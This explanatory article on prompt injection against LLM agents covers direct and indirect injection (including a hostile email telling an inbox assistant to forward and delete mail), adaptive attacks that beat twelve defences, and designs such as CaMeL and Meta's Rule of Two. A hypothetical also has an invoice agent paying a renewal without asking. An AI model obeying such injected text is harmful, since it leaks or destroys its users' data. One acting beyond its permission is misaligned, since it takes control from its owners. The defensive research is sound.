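# Should some AI systems wait until they can be made secure? The arguments and the record

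## What is the claim, and which AI systems does it concern?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. The attacker writes text that the model will read, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction and ignores what the user or developer asked for. The attack was named in September 2022, and nobody has since found a defence that provably stops it every time. Within days of the naming, someone suggested that some AI systems should perhaps wait until such a defence exists. The dispute has since centred on agents, systems that read strangers' text and can also act on private data, which AI companies have released despite the lack of such a defence.

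### One stream of text

A language model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a sequence. The sequence contains both the developer's instructions and the material the model is to work on. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model does not distinguish between data and instructions: "there is only ever 'next token'".

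A developer could build an early translation service on GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, by writing "Translate the following text from English to French" and adding the customer's text at the end. Riley Goodside, who was experimenting with the model, entered text asking it to ignore those directions and output "Haha pwned!!", and GPT-3 did so. He then added a warning to the developer's part that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not follow them, but he got the same answer. A day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

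Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs. Model makers introduced a "system prompt", a slot reserved for the developer's instructions. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2023) used GPT-4's system prompt to tell the model to translate everything into French, but a few lines of user text still got it to answer like an eighteenth-century pirate.

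In these cases the person typing is the attacker, which makes the injection direct. The first public case involved a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. Strangers soon got it to threaten the president. Direct injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking, where a user uses prompts to get a model to break its maker's rules. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as a problem that embarrasses someone else.

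Indirect prompt injection, introduced by Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) in *Not what you've signed up for*, is the more serious variety. The attacker never interacts with the victim's assistant, but plants text where the model will read it, such as on a web page, in a code library or in an email. One of their demonstrations targeted Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that could read whatever page the user had open. Invisible text on the page got the assistant to secretly find out the user's name and then offer a link with the name hidden in its address, so that a click would send it to the attacker. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a report from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, notes that, unlike direct injection, the injected text can displace the user's request as well as the developer's instructions. The user, who has done nothing wrong, may not notice anything odd.

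Usage has drifted toward this second meaning. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) defines the attack as one carried out by a third party, not by the user or the AI.

### An assistant with an inbox

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any software the model can call, for instance to search the web, send an email or run code. The model picks a tool, the result is added to the sequence of tokens, and the model picks its next step from the longer sequence. Willison also found that OpenAI's press material has used a looser definition, in which an agent is a system that can work independently on the user's behalf. The tools-in-a-loop definition is more useful for security because it shows where outside text comes in and where actions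 go out.

Even without an attacker, the loop makes an agent less predictable than ordinary software. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a company that uses an agent to process invoices. The agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep the work going. A clerk would recognise this as a new contract and ask someone, and a conventional program would stop because its rules don't cover the case, but the agent may pay without asking. The guide also warns that retrieved documents can shape an agent's behaviour as directly as the user's instructions.

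Suppose an assistant manages a woman's email, and she asks it to summarize what came in overnight. The assistant calls its email tool, which adds the text of every new message to the sequence. One message, from a stranger, contains instructions to forward the three most interesting recent emails to an outside address, delete them, and delete the message itself. If the model treats those instructions as part of its task, it uses the permissions she gave it to forward and delete the emails, then gives her a summary. She hasn't opened an attachment or clicked on anything. The attack may fail on some runs, because models don't respond identically each time, but the attacker can easily send another email.

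Willison wrote the hostile message in April 2023 with a real prototype in mind, a voice assistant that the developer Justin Alvey had built to search his mail and send replies. Companies that make agents have since published similar examples. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes an "Email-Bot" that a spam message turns against its owner, and OpenAI describes an agent that is supposed to answer overnight email and ends up sharing bank statements. Critics and companies agree that the attack is possible but disagree about what to do.

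Much less is at stake when an AI system has no tools. If someone pastes the stranger's email into a plain chatbot and asks for a summary, the worst result will probably be a strange summary.

### The claim of September 2022

Willison had come close to the claim on 16 September, when he wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he wanted to be confident he could secure software of this kind before he committed to shipping any. He applied that standard to his own work, then made it general a day later in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022). Most of the second post argues against a popular remedy, using a second language model to catch injections aimed at the first. Near the end, he discusses what developers should do if no solution is found, and writes that some systems "should not be built at all until we have a robust solution".

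The sentence opens with "There may be", and people who repeat the claim tend to lose the hedge. By a robust solution Willison meant a guarantee, on the ground that attackers will find whatever gap a 99% defence leaves. But he did not ask for a guarantee everywhere. The passage is about learning to live with the problem, and it sets several uses aside:

- uses where someone types something malicious and gets a weird answer that only he sees;
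- applications that can do without paragraphs of untrusted text and accept only a controlled subset of language, which a filter might be able to police;
- applications for which a defence that works 95% of the time is good enough (he does not say which these are);
- systems in which a person stands between the model and any particularly dangerous consequence.

He was worried about software that takes untrusted input and then publishes the response or passes it to a programming language interpreter. In September 2022, only a few experiments fit that description. ChatGPT was not yet public, and the products people now apply the sentence to did not exist.

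Read literally, the last exemption covers many of those products. An inbox assistant that drafts replies and waits for its owner to press "send" has a person in the loop. But Willison has come to put less weight on human approval. In April 2023 he recommended that assistants show the user an email before sending it, while noting that an attacker could still trick the user into clicking a link that carries data away. By August 2025 he doubted that ordinary users could make good security decisions about browser agents, and a year later he wrote that "confirmation fatigue is real". The exemption covers people who read what they approve, but it is much less clear that it covers people who approve so many requests that they stop reading them.

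Kai Greshake went further in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, published in March 2023, a month after the paper on indirect injection that he had led. His subtitle was "We cannot deploy the current crop of LLMs safely". Microsoft and Google were racing to put language models into search, email and office software, and he wanted robust defences to come first. He described assistants that would spy on their owners and spread an injection to all their contacts, like a computer worm. He also counted plain ChatGPT as vulnerable, because people paste in documents written by others. In a disclaimer at the end, he limited the claim to existing models and said he did not think the technology was dead. The earlier paper, written with colleagues, is milder. It calls for better defences and for "safe and responsible deployment" but does not ask anyone to wait.

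Willison sorts systems by what happens when the attack succeeds, while Greshake, in his headline, condemns a generation of models whatever their use. Greshake's claim is harder to defend because it also covers a chatbot that merely produces a strange summary when attacked, and the worst harms in his essay come from assistants connected to mail, memory and the web. If it covered only those assistants, it would nearly match Willison's. In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) made a claim about as broad as Greshake's, but only about agents: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." He concluded only that everybody should stop and think before deploying one.

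### Which systems have the dangerous combination

Willison's June 2025 post supplied a test that the 2022 sentence lacked. An agent has what Willison calls the lethal trifecta if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out. An attacker who can get text in front of such an agent can ask it to fetch the private data and send it to him.

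The inbox assistant gets all three from one permission, because the mailbox is private, anybody can write to it, and the assistant can send mail. An AI browser, a web browser whose agent reads pages and acts in the user's logged-in accounts, also has all three. GPT-3's translation service had only the exposure to untrusted text.

The test also covers systems that seem less risky than these. An ordinary chatbot that remembers past conversations and can open web pages meets all three conditions, because the address of a page it requests can carry information to whoever runs the site. Willison noted this of Anthropic's Claude in July 2026. Coding agents often meet them too. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, released a connector that let an agent read public bug reports and private code and publish changes. In May 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner showed that a hostile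 bug report could make an agent using the connector reveal the names of its user's private projects.

Sometimes users assemble the dangerous combination themselves, and no company has released it. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for plugging tools into language models, lets users join an email tool from one supplier to a database tool from another. Each tool may be acceptable alone. Willison sees nothing the vendors can do in that case, and he advises users not to combine the three. A claim about what companies should build or release does not apply well to these systems.

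The test covers data theft, but in the email the stranger also asked for deletion, which needs no channel to the outside. Meta's Rule of Two includes such cases by widening the last condition to any agent that can "change state or communicate externally", so that deleting messages or paying a bill also counts. Willison used a similar criterion in June 2026, when he advised against deploying a production system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. The claim therefore concerns systems where a stranger's text can reach the model and the model can then do something serious, a somewhat larger group than the trifecta alone suggests. Data theft is the best documented case.

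### Four strengths of the claim

"These systems should wait" can mean at least four things, and they ask different people to hold back.

| Strength | Who has to hold back | What happens to the inbox assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Do not build | Developers | Nobody writes it, even as a prototype |
| Do not release | The company that owns it | It runs inside the company, and customers cannot get it |
| Do not grant certain permissions | The designer, or whoever sets it up | Customers get it, and it reads mail but cannot send or delete anything unsupervised |
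| Do not use for certain tasks | The buyer or the user | A law firm keeps it away from client correspondence |

Read literally, Willison's 2022 sentence is an instruction not to build. He took an equally strong position in August 2025 on browser extensions containing agents, a concept he expected to be "fatally flawed" and impossible to build safely. Two days later Anthropic announced one, Claude for Chrome, as a preview for invited users. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) praised the company's candour about the risks, then turned to release. He had trouble seeing how it could be a good idea "to unleash this pattern" without fully reliable protection. A preview by invitation falls between building and releasing, as did Alvey's voice assistant, which ran on his own phone. Greshake's "cannot deploy" is about release.

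Meta's Rule of Two is the clearest case of withholding permissions. The product can ship, but "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection", an agent may have no more than two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as human approval. Meta's Email-Bot could comply by reading only mail from trusted senders, or by sending new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them.

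David C advises people deciding whether to use a language model for a given job to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack as far as they can. If the system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". The analyst firm Gartner was blunter in its report *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. It wanted companies to block the browsers until the companies could manage the risks adequately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. In the same article, Javvad Malik of the security firm KnowBe4 objected that blanket bans seldom last, and preferred to assess each service separately.

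These positions also differ in what would end the wait. Willison's 2022 sentence and Meta's rule both make it depend on a research result. Gartner asked only that the risks be adequately managed, a lower bar that a business could decide it had met. It added that organisations with little appetite for risk might have to keep the block for longer. David C names no such event, because he thinks complete mitigation may never come. In effect, he advises against using language models for any task that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, at least while they work as they do now.

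The weakest version of the claim has support even among companies that release agents. OpenAI tells users to browse while logged out when a task doesn't need an account, and warns them against giving an agent broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed".

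## Why does prompt injection have no complete fix?

Several of those positions involve waiting for a research result, so it matters whether anyone can produce one. The most common form of SQL injection has a complete fix that doesn't require programmers to recognise malicious input, but it depends on a step that language models lack.

### How a database keeps commands and data apart

Suppose a bank's website looks up a balance by user name. A careless programmer builds the database command by joining `SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '`, whatever the visitor typed, and a closing quotation mark. If the visitor types `tom`, the database returns Tom's balance. But if he types `tom' or '1'='1`, the quotation mark after `tom` ends the name early, and the rest adds a condition to the command. The database receives a single string, which now selects every row where the name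 is Tom or where 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns everybody's balance.

OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, from a non-profit that works on software security, tells programmers to use parameterised queries instead. These work in a fixed order:

1. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder where the name will go: `WHERE user_name = ?`.
2. The database parses the command, working out which table it concerns and what condition it sets. In PostgreSQL's *PREPARE*, the manual page for one widely used database, this happens before any value arrives.
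3. The program sends the visitor's text separately, as the value for the placeholder.
4. The database runs the command it has already parsed. It looks for a customer whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1` and finds nobody.

The command is already fixed when the visitor's text arrives, so the text can't change it. Because the method doesn't depend on detecting attacks, it works just as well against inputs nobody has thought of yet.

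Even here, the guarantee covers only values, not table names, which OWASP recommends checking against a list of permitted names. And if the program never checks whose balance a visitor may see, he can still type another customer's name and see that customer's balance.

### What a language model does instead

Now suppose the command is "summarize this email" and the value is the email. The software splits both into tokens, converts each token into a list of numbers using the same table, and passes the whole sequence through the same layers of computation. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the numbers at each position with information from earlier positions. The model then predicts the first word of its summary from both the developer's command and the stranger's email, with no earlier step that parses the command and settles its meaning before the email arrives.

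Chat systems label the parts of a prompt by putting markers around the system prompt, the user's message and tool output, and model makers train their models to give tool output less authority. David C counts such training, along with attack detectors and ways of highlighting data, among attempts to "overlay" a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't inherently make it. A marker is more input to the model and only changes how likely each next token is, whereas a placeholder in a database query limits what the database can do with the text.

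Blocking an email's influence on the model altogether would leave the model unable to summarise the email. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), on his blog Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier compared LLMs to the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices. Phone companies could move the signals off that line, but "we can't separate an LLM's data from its commands", he wrote. He considered the data's influence on the model's behaviour a feature.

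### The confused deputy

David C wants security staff to stop treating prompt injection as a form of code injection and to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts an older one from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in a system directory because it recorded usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the file that held the company's billing records, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the records.

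Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the operators and the user, and no way to keep them apart. He proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise their holder to write to it. The operators give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies one for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability to supply for it, so typing the file's name has no effect.

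An inbox assistant is in a similar position to the compiler. It has its owner's permission to send mail, and it reads requests from strangers. Hardy could find the places in the compiler's code where it wrote each kind of file and tie each to the right authority. But when a model outputs a request to forward three emails, nothing in that output reliably shows whether the owner's words or the stranger's led to it. David C concludes that designers can fix a classical confused deputy but not this one. He tells them to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to rely more on limits outside the model.

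He writes in one sentence that the risk "can't be mitigated", but in his summary he says only that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever properly mitigate it. He explains why the fix for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection, but his argument doesn't rule out a different kind of fix.

### Labels against style

Training might still teach a model to respect the markers so consistently that the missing boundary hardly mattered. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how close current training comes to this. They wrapped each of a set of ordinary web passages in the markers for five sources in turn: the system prompt, the user, the model's own reasoning, its replies, and tool output. Then they trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same each time, the classifier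 could learn only from the markers' effect on that activity.

They next applied the classifier to real conversations and changed the markers. Across four models, text written in the style of a user still scored 76–88% as user text when the markers labelled it as tool output, and never more than 20% as tool output. Inside these models, the style of the text mattered more than its label.

These scores also predicted which attacks would work. One test made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a secret file while it summarized a web page. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the planted command registered least as user text, and 70% where it registered most. A separate experiment suggests that style is a cause. Attack texts that imitated a trusted source succeeded 61% of the time, but 10% after a rewrite that kept the argument and removed the imitation.

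Ye and colleagues infer that models resist attacks mainly by recognising familiar ones. Standard injections worked in at most 2% of runs on all but one of the models they attacked, but an unfamiliar kind worked in 56–70% of runs. The classifier tests, though, covered only four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave open whether better design or training could separate the sources cleanly.

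### Twelve defences and a persistent attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published or commercial defences, ten aimed mainly at prompt injection and two mainly at jailbreaks. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, thought the original tests were too easy, because designers had typically used a fixed set of known attacks or generic automated attacks with little computing power.

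Their own attacks were adaptive. The attacker proposes some texts, tries them on the defended system, scores how close each came to working, and uses the best to produce the next batch. They ran this loop in four ways:

- A gradient attack uses the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes of token would help.
- A reinforcement-learning attack trains a second language model to write attack texts, rewarding it when they work.
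- A search attack has a language model vary the most promising texts over many generations, much like selective breeding.
- A public contest let more than 500 people try by hand.

For each defence they picked the method they thought most likely to succeed.

| Approach | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Prompts that stress the real task or forbid harmful behaviour | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, above 95% each; RPO, 98% |
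| Training on known attacks | StruQ, every case tested; MetaSecAlign, 96%; Circuit Breakers, 100% |
| Separate models that filter out attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, above 90% each; PIGuard, 71% |
| Secret checks that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, every case tested; MELON, 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

MetaSecAlign had let through 2% of the standard fixed attacks, and the two prompting defences as little as 1%. Nasr and colleagues compared the automated search with human contestants on a subset of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

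A rate of 95% means roughly that an attacker who could keep trying eventually found something that worked in 95% of test cases, not that 95 of every 100 hostile emails would get through. The search attack on the filters also received the filter's confidence score after each try, which a stranger sending email may not get. Nasr and colleagues allowed large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They warn against ranking the defences by these figures, since the tests differed, and they still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

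The study shows that twelve defences failed and that their original tests had badly overstated their strength. It does not show that all defences fail. Another might hold, although, as Nasr and colleagues point out, no experiment could prove that it does. None of the twelve uses ordinary code to restrict which actions an agent may take after reading untrusted text.

### When the email might be telling the truth

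All these defences assume that the problem is an instruction hidden in data. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that an agent would remain vulnerable even if its designers perfectly separated instructions from data. Its example is an email that asks for a travel refund and states, as a fact, that the department head has approved it. The agent should probably act on that statement if it is true, so ignoring everything in the email would then be a mistake, but if the statement is false, acting on it gives the attacker what they wanted.

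To test existing defences on cases like this, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the emails in each pair identical except for one clause. In one version, the clause claims that somebody has already authorised the assistant to send a reply. In the other it says, for instance, that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contains the usual vocabulary of attacks. They then tested whether two classifiers from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could tell the versions apart. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

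The test is hard for the classifiers. The first version is an attack because the user never gave the authorisation, and the email doesn't contain that fact. More training on emails would not supply it. The scores therefore show the limits of any filter that sees only the incoming message, and are weak evidence of how well these two classifiers catch ordinary injections.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also gave the emails to an assistant built on Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, whose user had asked only for a summary. The assistant sent a reply in 54.0% of cases with the false claim and 49.8% without it. A version trained to resist prompt injection did worse, replying in 88.2% and 85.1% of cases. The false claim raised each model's rate by only a few percentage points, so most of these errors did not depend on it and happened because the assistant went beyond the user's request.

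Deception succeeded far more often when the attacker could adapt. An automated attacker with up to three series of 15 attempts succeeded against an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Its most common method was to invent an earlier message in which the user gave permission.

These experiments are based on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information and the conditions under which it is shared. For example, a doctor may send a patient's records to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the theory to everything an agent does. On this view, no fixed rule about wording can separate legitimate requests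 from attacks, because the same words can be either, depending on the context.

A short proof supports the argument. Suppose two situations look identical to the agent after it has checked everything it can. In one, the department head approved the refund, and in the other, an attacker invented the approval. The agent has the same information in both, so it must pay with the same probability, *p*. It wrongly pays the attacker with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more.

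The theorem applies only when an agent faces two such situations and can't tell them apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't claim that every agent will. If the agent can look up the approval in a finance system that the attacker can't alter, it can distinguish the two situations and the theorem doesn't apply. The proof doesn't use any fact about language models, so a clerk who can't reach the department head has the same problem. Organisations deal with it by giving clerks someone to ask. The "may always" in the title therefore depends on a forecast that agents working alone will keep encountering claims they can't check.

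### Has anyone proved it impossible?

Schneier has made the pessimistic case more strongly than most, calling prompt injection "an existential problem" in August 2025 and saying that most developers were pretending it wasn't there. That October, he and Barath Raghavan argued in *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem*, published on Schneier on Security, that it "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs" because "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges". This is overstated if taken literally, since role markers do label tokens, but nothing makes the model obey the labels. Their January 2026 article, *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, calls the problem "unsolvable" without the "might", but in the next paragraph they admit that "we honestly don't know" whether a model could be immune while taking commands and untrusted text through the same channel.

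The evidence better supports that admission. Two groups published impossibility theorems in 2026, but neither shows that every language model must be vulnerable to prompt injection.

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) study wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. They give every prompt a danger score and count it as safe if the score is below a threshold. They prove that no wrapper can do all of the following: give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every prompt safe. A wrapper that meets the first two conditions fails the third. It leaves unchanged a series of safe prompts whose scores rise towards the threshold, and because it treats similar prompts similarly, it must also leave unchanged the prompt they approach. That prompt's score is exactly at the threshold, so it does not count as safe.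 Bhatt and colleagues verified the mathematics in Lean, a proof-checking language.

The basic theorem guarantees only a borderline failure. To show that a whole region of unsafe prompts gets through, Bhatt and colleagues need a further assumption about how steeply the danger rises near the threshold. Real prompts are also strings of separate tokens, with no smooth path between them. The version for a finite set of prompts shows that a wrapper that makes every prompt safe must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. Replacing every suspicious email with a blank message does that, and may be a reasonable tradeoff. Bhatt and colleagues say their results don't cover training, changes to the model's architecture, output filters, human review or systems that can reject a prompt.

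*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) proves that, for a certain kind of system, no mechanism working only inside it can guarantee perfect protection, in a sense the paper defines. The theorem applies if trusted and untrusted text go through the same internal computation, if nothing beyond an attacker's reach keeps them apart, and if decisions such as whether to call a tool come out of that computation. An ordinary agent with no outside controls meets all three conditions.

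One step of the proof concerns how well anything could tell, from the model's internal numbers, who supplied a piece of text. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

Here TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the numbers for the two kinds of text are. It is 0 if the numbers follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best possible test for telling the two kinds apart would be wrong 1% of the time. For single tokens, some overlap is certain, because a word such as "you" has the same numbers whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, where the numbers also reflect the surrounding text and markers, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap without proving it. Measurements by Ye and colleagues make that assumption plausible for the four models they examined.

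A bigger limitation is how Pant and colleagues define protection. They require an agent's decisions about tools and permissions to stay the same when someone rewords or re-encodes untrusted text without changing its meaning. By that definition, an agent that obeyed every stranger's request, however it was worded, would pass, while one that refused an attack 99.9% of the time in one wording and 99.8% in another would fail. Finally, they argue that finite training cannot certify consistent behaviour across infinitely many encodings. That rules out one kind of guarantee, but it doesn't show that every model is vulnerable to some attack.

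Pant and colleagues also name three designs that their theorem does not cover. Two would require changing the model, either to process trusted and untrusted text separately or to put hard limits on how attention carries information between them. The third is ordinary software outside the model that decides whether each tool call goes ahead, which a developer can add to an existing model. For the inbox assistant, such software might allow mail only to addresses the owner has approved, whatever the model outputs. It still couldn't check whether the department head had approved the refund unless someone connected it to a record of approvals.

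## Which agents can be secured today, and what do they give up?

A check outside the model is useful only if the agent can still do its job. Most designers decide what the agent will do before it reads any untrusted content, which suits tasks whose steps can be listed in advance.

### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes requests from the user and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, passes work between them.

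Suppose the user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the email as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only that name. When the privileged model sends a command to summarize `$VAR1`, the controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2`, and shows it to the user. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot delete anything.

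The controller may pass the quarantined model's answer straight to the privileged model only if it can verify the answer, for instance by checking that it is one of a fixed set of categories, because any free text could carry a new injection.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker can also use the summary to trick the user, perhaps into pasting an encoded copy of her mail into a website.

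### One request through CaMeL

The design had another flaw, which researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 when they published a successor called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the flaw with one of their examples. A user asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. In the Dual LLM design, the quarantined model looks up the address in the notes, but it may return an attacker's address if the attacker has planted text there. The privileged model receives only a variable name, so it follows the user's plan with the wrong address and sends the document to the attacker.

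CaMeL handles the same request as follows.

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, along these lines:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = ask_quarantined("Bob's address", notes)
title    = ask_quarantined("document Bob wants", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send(document, to=address)
```

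2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes and attaches labels recording where they came from and who may read them.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns an address and a title. The interpreter knows that both came from the notes, so it labels them as untrusted too.
4. Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might let the email go if the address is already among the user's trusted contacts, and otherwise require her approval.

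The attacker's address is not a trusted contact, so the interpreter pauses and prompts the user for approval. The check doesn't depend on the injection's wording, so no rewording can get around it.

An injection can still change the title, and if the policy lets Bob read the file the attacker chose, Bob gets the wrong document. If the user had asked for a summary of the notes, an injection could have made the summary false. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL's designers explicitly left out attacks that only alter text. The designers also demonstrated two ways information could leak indirectly, one of them through error messages.

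The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a simulated environment with 97 user tasks, such as paying bills and managing a calendar, and 629 attack cases. Narisetty and colleagues report that an agent with CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within CaMeL's stated threat model succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens.

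CaMeL can reduce task completion by much more than seven percentage points. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks for AgentDojo's environments, tested CaMeL with smaller models. Without an attack, GPT-5.4-mini completed 77.2% of tasks undefended and 52.6% with CaMeL. GPT-4o-mini dropped from 66.7% to 26.3%. The generated attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini 8.7% of the time without CaMeL and 1.8% with it.

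One likely reason is that the privileged model has to write a working program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent can work out the structure of a tool's output by reading it, but CaMeL's planner must be given that structure beforehand. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) therefore adds a full description of each tool's output before testing, and describes this as a modest job that developers do once. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt.

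Someone also has to write and update the policies. The CaMeL paper gives this and confirmation fatigue as reasons why prompt injection is "not fully solved". Willison, who had waited two and a half years for a credible defence, welcomed CaMeL as the first he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. But he was uneasy about any system that requires its users to think about security policies, because he finds them hard himself.

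### Six patterns and the Rule of Two

CaMeL belongs to a larger family of designs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text it has read cannot trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | Limit on the agent | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a list of ready-made actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it sits in the results |
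| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a constrained answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for its own document |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles untrusted text only by name | Corrupt the values behind those names |
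| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the values that the program uses |
| Context-minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

A plan-then-execute assistant can send today's schedule to the user's boss. Its plan has two steps, reading the calendar and emailing a named address. A hostile calendar invitation can change the email's contents but cannot add a recipient or a third step.

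The patterns rule out an assistant that reads a person's files with unrestricted use of the command line and chooses each command based on the last file it read. Limiting the assistant to a fixed list of commands would not make it secure, because commands that look harmless can do damage in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even if the assistant had only the commands for finding and moving files, an injection could still get it to look for sensitive documents and copy them to a public network drive. They would instead have isolated models label each file, so that a hostile file could affect only how that file is handled.

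Coding agents give up the most. In the safest design proposed in "Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections", the agent never reads outside code or documentation directly. A quarantined model reads it instead and passes on a list of functions in a strict format, with names limited to 30 characters, for example. An injection is unlikely to survive that conversion, but the agent also loses every explanation and worked example that a programmer would want to read. The paper concludes that developers can secure agents built for one application, while "securing general-purpose agents remains out of reach with current capabilities".

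Meta's Rule of Two is a coarser test that counts how many of three restricted properties an agent has, without prescribing how to build it. The rule permits Meta's example of a research assistant that can visit any website and fill in forms, if the assistant runs in an isolated browser with no logged-in accounts and has little private information beyond the user's request. It forbids the unsupervised Email-Bot, which has all three properties.

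An agent may also change category partway through a session. It could research a question on the open internet, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens the company's internal files. Any injection it picked up online would still be in its context, but the agent would have no way to send the files out.

The rule limits the damage from a successful attack but does little to prevent one. An attacker who hijacks the research assistant can still feed the user false findings or submit junk through web forms, and Meta says the rule doesn't cover misinformation or spam. It also admits that some popular uses, such as running an agent in the background, will be hard to fit into the rule.

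### When the plan has to change

All the patterns work best when the agent can decide at the start what it needs to do. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan. A defence that holds an agent to its original plan therefore loses little on that benchmark, though it could lose more elsewhere.

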